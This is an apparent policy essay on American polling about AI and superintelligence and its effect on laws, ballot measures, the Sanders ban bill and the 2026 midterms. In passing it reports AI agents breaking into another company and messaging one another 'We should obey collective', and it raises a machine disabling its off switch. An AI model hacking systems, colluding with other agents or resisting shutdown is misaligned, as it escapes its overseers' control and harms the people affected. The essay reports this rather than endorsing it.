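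63% − 21% = 42%

These voters see a ban as a fallback. The institute found the same pattern when it asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Support for keeping them out of the local area was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included rules.

The question's wording favoured the standards. They would require companies to prevent AI from evading human control or being used to make biological weapons, while the no-regulation option made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Few people would choose that option, whatever they thought of regulation. The comparison between standards and a ban is more informative, but it also favours standards because the wording implied that they would work. Voters who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence might have chosen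 differently if the question had mentioned that doubt.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These are among the highest figures in any recent poll on AI, but neither statement included any drawbacks. The survey also gave no details of how the switch would work, or what would stop a capable machine from disabling it.

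A YouGov survey for the institute in September 2023 found that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The Sentience Institute found the same level of support that year for a ban on AI smarter than humans. Opposition was already high three years before the incidents of summer 2026, but the surveys' questions differ too much in wording to show whether it has grown since.

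### Slower than now and faster than China

CBS News found that most Americans want AI to slow down and that most also think the US must develop it faster than China. In other polls, large majorities chose safety over winning the race. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between caution and competition. In an undated survey, the conservative polling group America's New Majority Project instead asked people to compare two dangers.

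| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Careful development to manage risks to the US, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the rest of the world matters more | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | How important several aims are, each rated separately | About 80% rated human control highly important, and slightly under half said so of competing with China |
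| CBS News | Whether the US needs to develop AI faster than China | Most agreed |
| America's New Majority Project | Whether the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI or rapid AI development in the US is the greater risk to American safety | More chose the Chinese Communist Party |

People are less likely to support competing on AI when it means giving up safety than when it requires no sacrifice. Support is highest when the question describes Chinese leadership in AI as a danger to Americans, which makes racing look like the safe choice. America's New Majority Project tells readers how to use this result, noting that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but adds that only a minority favors rapid development.

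The two answers in the CBS poll needn't contradict each other. A person can hold both if the pace they want satisfies

China's pace < desired American pace < current American pace

People can consistently want the US both to slow down and to stay ahead of China if they believe the US is comfortably ahead or expect China to slow down too. The two wishes conflict only if slowing down would let China overtake. In that case, the forced choices suggest that most Americans would put safety first, but they are weaker evidence than they look because "safe and responsible" is hard to reject and pollsters didn't tell respondents what falling behind would mean. Nor did the pollsters ask the hardest version of the question, which is whether the US should slow down even if China then built superintelligence first.

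Quinnipiac asked about a smaller trade-off and found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. In 2024, before the recent alarms, TIME reported polling in which large majorities of voters in both parties rejected the argument that the US should compete with China by racing ahead without domestic rules.

### Risk, trust and regulation

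People who worry more about AI want more regulation, but worry isn't the only thing that matters. Justin Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults. They separated soft regulation, such as slowing AI development, from strong regulation, such as banning some kinds of AI, and examined which attitudes predicted support for each. In simplified form, an analysis of this kind fits an equation:

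support = a + b₁ × perceived risk + b₂ × trust in government + b₃ × trust in AI companies + b₄ × trust in AI systems

Each b is the change in support associated with a one-point rise in that attitude, holding the other three constant. People who perceived more risk or had more trust in government were more supportive of both soft and strong regulation. People who trusted AI companies or AI systems were less supportive of restrictions.

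Because each person answered only once, the analysis can't show that worry or trust makes people want regulation, though both are plausible causes.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) also shows that people who are more worried about AI are more likely to want stricter regulation, though many who are less worried want it too. Of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm.

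At least a third of Americans probably want more AI regulation from a government they don't expect to do the job well. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, 74% of Americans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. People who hold both views may distrust AI companies even more than the government.

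People also disagree about who should be in charge, and here too the list of options matters. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, international scientific organisations came first and the companies developing AI came fourth. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, respondents were split between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and the results included no scientific body. Some people who chose the industry may have wanted expertise and seen no other option that offered it.

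The link between trust in government and support for regulation may also have changed since 2023, when a Democrat was president. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and in the Fox News poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which most people had confidence in the government to regulate AI. If political loyalty explains part of what Bullock and colleagues found, trust in government could now predict less support for regulation.

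### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans barely differ when asked about keeping AI under control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. The parties differed more when other pollsters asked what the government should do or had done.

- A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.
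- In Politico's poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. Trump voters were almost evenly split, since 40% wanted development to continue.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. This question invites partisanship, because a Republican who says "too little" is criticising a Republican administration.

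Party differences may be growing. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, after Trump had rejected a slowdown, the figures in the AP-NORC poll were 76% and 54%. The polls used different samples and answer options, which could explain the wider gap, but it is also consistent with some Republicans adopting Trump's position.

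AI was still less partisan than other issues in early 2026. When Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump, 24% of respondents said "about the same" for AI regulation, a higher share than for any other area.

Age differences depend on the poll. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a 2025 Harris poll in which 91% of baby boomers and 63% of millennials favoured slower AI development, but so did 74% of the younger Generation Z. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the same month, Pew Research Center found a gap of only four points between its youngest and oldest groups. Pew's figures deserve more weight, because opt-in panels like the institute's are especially unreliable for young adults.

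Young people may be more divided than older people. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, the 16% of adults who were happy for superhuman AI to go ahead under current conditions were disproportionately young and male. But the Los Angeles Times reports that in the autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60.

### Do people who want a ban vote on it?

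Very few can have done so in early summer 2026. In the survey that Jain reports, only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Suppose that all of them were among the 58% of registered voters who opposed companies building superintelligent AI in September. Then the share of opponents for whom AI was a top issue would be

6 / 58 ≈ 10%

The share could not have been higher than this unless AI became more important to voters between the two surveys. It was probably lower, because some people who care a great deal about AI want more of it or care about an AI issue other than superintelligence.

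AI seems to be rising from this low level. Gizmodo reports a survey in which it ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other. Voters may be thinking of jobs when they rank it, since nearly four in five in the same survey were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA notes that the 62% figure was about the same as in August 2025.

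Voters who care about superintelligence still need a candidate who shares their view. Few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. If both candidates in a race promise to keep AI under human control, or neither mentions it, a supporter of a ban cannot express that preference by voting.

People may also give superintelligence little weight when choosing a senator because they think it is inevitable. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected anything to prevent it, although 64% thought it should never be developed or should wait for proof of safety. At least 31% must therefore have expected superhuman AI while wanting it stopped or delayed. Residents have more reason to oppose a data centre planned nearby, because a county board can refuse permission, but they may be objecting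 only to the noise and the electricity bill.

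## Have public attitudes changed what governments do?

Congress had passed no law against building superintelligence by December 2026, despite strong public support for limits. Dozens of towns and counties had restricted data centres, and at least three states had laws denying legal personhood to AI. Public opinion clearly led to most of the local restrictions. It had little to do with the personhood laws, and its effect on national policy is hard to detect.

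### How to tell whether opinion mattered

A government can do what the public wants for reasons of its own. The influence of opinion is a difference between two things:

influence = what the government did − what it would have done if the public had felt differently

Nobody can observe what a government would have done, so the evidence has to be indirect. It is strongest when four things are true.

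- People held the opinion before officials acted.
- The measure resembles what people asked for.
- Officials cite public opinion, or change course as if they feared it.
- No other cause explains the measure equally well.

Political scientists have found that American policy often follows public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) found that state policies matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on issues people cared about.

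Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect across 1,779 policy questions once they accounted for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups. Critics reply that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. On either view, a widespread but weakly held opinion should have little effect when a wealthy industry opposes it, and public opinion about AI was in that position at the start of 2026.

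### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

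The coalition was unusually broad. It included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Religious leaders also signed, including an adviser to the pope. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes signatories with different worries. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore repeated the worry about control from his letter to Trump. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, saw a threat to "the very foundations of our common humanity", which is close to a symbolic threat. The statement gave no reason for the prohibition, so people with any of these fears could sign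 it.

The statement made public opinion part of its demand, and the institute released its own poll alongside it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, whether or not they objected to superintelligence. In the same poll, 64% wanted it never built, or not built until it is safe.

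The White House was not receptive. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the director of its science office had recently dismissed existential risk, and its AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week before the launch. In March 2026, campaigners released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and another poll, in which 69% supported a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and 9% opposed it. Neither text was binding. They made it easier for politicians to see that they could oppose superintelligence without limiting their appeal to one party's voters, but there is no sign that they changed federal policy.

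### Senator Sanders's bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first bill in Congress to take up a demand like this one, went further than the statement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The department would then have to approve each advanced system before release.

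The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and that people who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence as they worked on the bill. Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing systems arguably do. According to The Standard, the bill they introduced includes only systems that surpass human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

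Public concern came well before the bill. The bill's temporary pause resembles what most people say they want, but only about three in ten supported a permanent ban, which the bill also includes. Sanders didn't present the bill as a response to polls. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the summer's break-ins by AI agents, AI-designed viruses, and the companies' broken safety promises.

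Some of Bernie Sanders' language appeals to fear of an artificial mind. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. His office also quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". These sound conspiratorial, and a reader could easily find them creepier than the break-in. But his stated reason for the ban is loss of control, and he would presumably not object to a strange machine that reliably obeyed.

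The incidents are another possible explanation for the bill, but only a partial one. In March, months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of data centres until Congress protected the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence". He has also spent his career attacking concentrated wealth, and in his announcement he calls the heads of AI companies oligarchs, so he might have proposed something similar whatever the polls showed.

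The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, gave the sponsors credit but asked for "a more measured approach".

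### Laws that deny machines personhood

A few US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or sue someone. Companies already have legal personhood. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

The text of these laws suggests that they were meant to block legal rights for nature rather than prompted by fear of artificial minds. Idaho's law covers environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects as well as AI, and Utah's also covers bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Environmental campaigners had been trying to win legal rights for rivers and lakes, including the Great Salt Lake, and opponents wanted to stop them.

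The timing also counts against public pressure as the cause of these laws. Idaho's governor signed its law months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people can have had a view on whether a chatbot should be able to sue. The laws do match public opinion, since most Americans say they are reluctant to give civil rights even to a machine that can feel. But people agreeing with a law after it passes doesn't show that they influenced it, and the campaign against rights for nature explains the laws better.

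House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient under state law and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, was worried about machines taking over the powers of a spouse, such as making financial decisions for someone. The bill would also keep owners and developers responsible for any harm. Keeping them responsible is much the same reason Pope Leo XIV gave for opposing AI personhood, and it applies whether or not machines can feel.

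The declaration of nonsentience is odder, because legislators can't settle by vote whether a machine feels anything. If a later machine did feel pain, Ohio's courts would still have to proceed as though it didn't. Refusing personhood also doesn't limit what a machine can do. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without needing any legal rights, so none of the three laws in force would have stopped them.

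### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

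The accord came after months of public worry and five weeks before an election, which is consistent with an attempt to reassure voters. But its content fits that explanation less well, because most voters want mandatory standards and the accord leaves the companies in charge. Casar had made the same objection to voluntary commitments a week earlier, telling reporters that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

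There are also explanations for the accord other than public opinion. Several of the companies had been asking for some kind of restraint since Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown on 12 September, and OpenAI needed to repair its reputation after the summer. A voluntary accord also suited a president who opposed binding rules. Public opinion may have affected the decision to sign an accord publicly, while the companies and the White House decided its contents.

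### Why towns turned against data centres

Public opinion has had its clearest effect on data centre policy. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten states on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio. Other trackers give slightly different totals. The measures included bans, limits on energy use and advisory votes. Voters took the restrictive side in every contest except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Where the measures were binding, voters made the rules themselves, so the effect of opinion doesn't have to be inferred from officials' decisions.

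Distrust of AI seems to explain only a small part of the opposition to data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 1,000 American adults were asked about data centres and explained their opposition in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed having one in their community, including 52% of Republicans. The environment was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by quality of life, such as noise, at 15%. Another 10% mentioned utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry, and the one respondent in this group whom the researchers quote wanted better regulation and proof of safety.

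Practical complaints therefore outnumbered complaints about AI by about four to one. But people tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and somebody who dislikes AI may think water supplies make a better argument at a county meeting. Two other findings suggest that AI matters more than the 13% figure implies. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, opposition to data centres was much lower when the alternative included rules on AI. Some people seem to oppose a local data centre because it is the only part of AI they can vote against.

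Even so, most of this is not fear of an artificial mind. People can distrust AI because of jobs or the companies, and a data center would be just as noisy if it ran ordinary software.

Politicians have responded to public opposition to data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium. His reversal is good evidence that he feared public opinion, but the continued permits show why it is worth checking whether officials do what they announce.

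### AI in the elections of 3 November

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one. That is a large change from early summer, when 6% of registered voters named AI among their two most important issues.

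Much of the change comes from asking a different question, since voters can call any number of issues major factors but can name only two as most important. The exit poll question also joined AI to data centres, so it's unclear how many people were thinking about electricity bills. CBS also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation because the networks have usually shared one exit poll.

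Voters in the 2026 midterms ranked other issues above AI. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, described in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten said they voted to express opposition to Trump, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him. Opposition to Trump explains a national swing better than AI does, since Democrats also gained among voters who were unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran.

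AI could still have decided some races. If one voter in fifty had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, the margin would have moved by four points. That is enough to change the result of a close race, but most polls would not detect it. The August survey found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and some of that preference remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Democrats campaigned against data centres, so some of their supporters may have opposed data centres because the party did, rather than supporting the party because of its position.

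The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, the other main network, wants lighter federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman.

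| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter regulation | Lighter regulation |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Share elected | 59% | 85% |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and two of its races were still undecided, so the win rates don't show that it had more influence. The best test of its influence was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but one race isn't enough to determine how many votes either group's spending changed.

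*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The Intercept's reporter thought they had pulled back after seeing how the public felt. Brockman also withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In Florida, Byron Donalds backed state regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed, even though the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

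The election also gave House seats to Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the new House will also include William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned against data centres and called for a pause on AI development.

### What legislatures have done since

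The outgoing Congress, which sits until January, has passed no major AI law since the election. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up an energy-permitting bill that would protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

The FRONTIER Act, the most important bill on AI safety, has become stricter. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first wrote in July would have set federal rules for developers of the most powerful models and overridden some state laws. Trahan, a Democrat, released an outline on 19 November that would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal rules do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte,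 a Republican, had not agreed to the changes. The election is the most likely reason for them, since Trahan will soon need fewer Republican votes. But the industry was already struggling to override the states in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

The measure closest to passing, a limit on exports of AI chips to China, stems from rivalry with China and has little to do with public fear. Members of both parties want to use the annual defence bill to impose it. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed a bill to limit these exports by 42 votes to 2 in January. A scandal in November over Nvidia's dealings with China then added to the pressure.

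Democrats can't do much alone. Opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 members vote to proceed, and Democrats will have 56 seats. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses:

House: 290 needed − 259 Democrats = 31 Republicans

Senate: 67 needed − 56 Democrats = 11 Republicans

A ban on superintelligence is unlikely to get enough votes to pass. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for one on the first day of the new Congress, along with a pause on advanced AI. Rules on reporting accidents are more likely to pass, and states with new Democratic majorities may act before Congress does.

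### When unease became law: genetically modified food

European governments once passed lasting laws in response to public unease about a technology seen as unnatural. Genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Officials had spent years calling British beef safe. Over the next three years, support for GM food fell in most EU countries, according to the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, and supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

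The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) products between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five EU governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. In 2003, the EU required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban GM crops without claiming that they are dangerous, and more than half have done so. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 70% of Europeans agreed that GM food was "fundamentally unnatural" and 61% that it made them uneasy.

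This case does well on the test because opinion worsened before the five governments acted, and they did roughly what people wanted. Other causes are possible, such as the wish to protect European farmers from American competition, but governments had those farmers to protect before 1996 too and imposed no moratorium.

Public unease alone wasn't enough to restrict GM food. Americans were uneasy about it too, and about nine in ten told pollsters they wanted labels, but Congress didn't pass a labelling law until 2016, and that law was weak and overrode a stricter one in Vermont. Europe went further partly because its law required approval for each GM product, so a few reluctant governments could stop sales by refusing to agree. American regulators treated most GM food like other food, so opponents had to win a new law against a large domestic industry. European shoppers could also easily refuse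 GM food, and they lost almost nothing by going without it.

AI in the United States mostly resembles American GM food. Companies can release a new model without a licence, the industry is domestic and rich, and about half of adults use its chatbots. Data centres resemble European GM food. They need permits, local boards can refuse them, and residents who object can still use ChatGPT. These differences explain better than how strongly people feel why the public has stopped data centres but not superintelligence. The Sanders bill's requirement for federal approval matters for the same reason, because it would make refusal the default. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing by executive order.

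### Should fear make policy?

Critics of rules based on fear can point to the same European history. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people neglect how unlikely an outcome is when it is vivid and dreadful, and that governments that follow them spend too much on the wrong dangers. Legislators who fear machine minds might likewise spend their time declaring chatbots nonsentient and overlook the risk that a system without feelings could learn to hack into banks.

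But the criticism depends on the danger being small. Rules on shutdown and outside testing could be useful even if a legislator votes for them because she finds the machines creepy. The practical risk is that fear also influences the details, for example by leading legislators to define the machines so broadly that the rules cover harmless software.

Others think public caution deserves weight whatever its source. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," says Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, in Hardin's announcement. People who would bear the risk of superintelligence are entitled to a say in whether to take it, just as Ohio voters can refuse a data centre without proving it would dry up their wells. The bioethicist Leon Kass went further in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), his case against human cloning, arguing that disgust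 can express wisdom people can't put into words.

Kass's argument is weaker than Aguirre's. Many people were also repelled by "test-tube babies" in the 1970s, and if governments had banned the procedure in response, millions of wanted children would not have been born. The public has the authority to decide how much risk to accept, but its unease is weak evidence of how large the risk is. There is also less reason to turn unease into law when the only objection is that a machine seems wrong to people who needn't use it. But a superintelligence that escaped control would affect everyone, including people who had never used it.

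Officials who oppose restrictions usually cite competition with China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. When surveys make them choose, most Americans put safety ahead of winning the race, so the president is discounting public opinion on this question. He could be right to do so if a Chinese superintelligence would be worse for Americans than a delay, which voters can't easily judge without classified information.

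But Trump's administration has not treated the race with China as its only concern. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. Officials who favour such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American hardware. That would be a strange gamble for someone who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, and commercial interests explain the sales at least as well. Competition with China is also a weaker argument against an agreement that would bind both countries. Sanders, Representative Ro Khanna and the Alliance for Secure AI urged Trump to seek one with Xi Jinping, although they disagree about whether the United States should pause before it has one.
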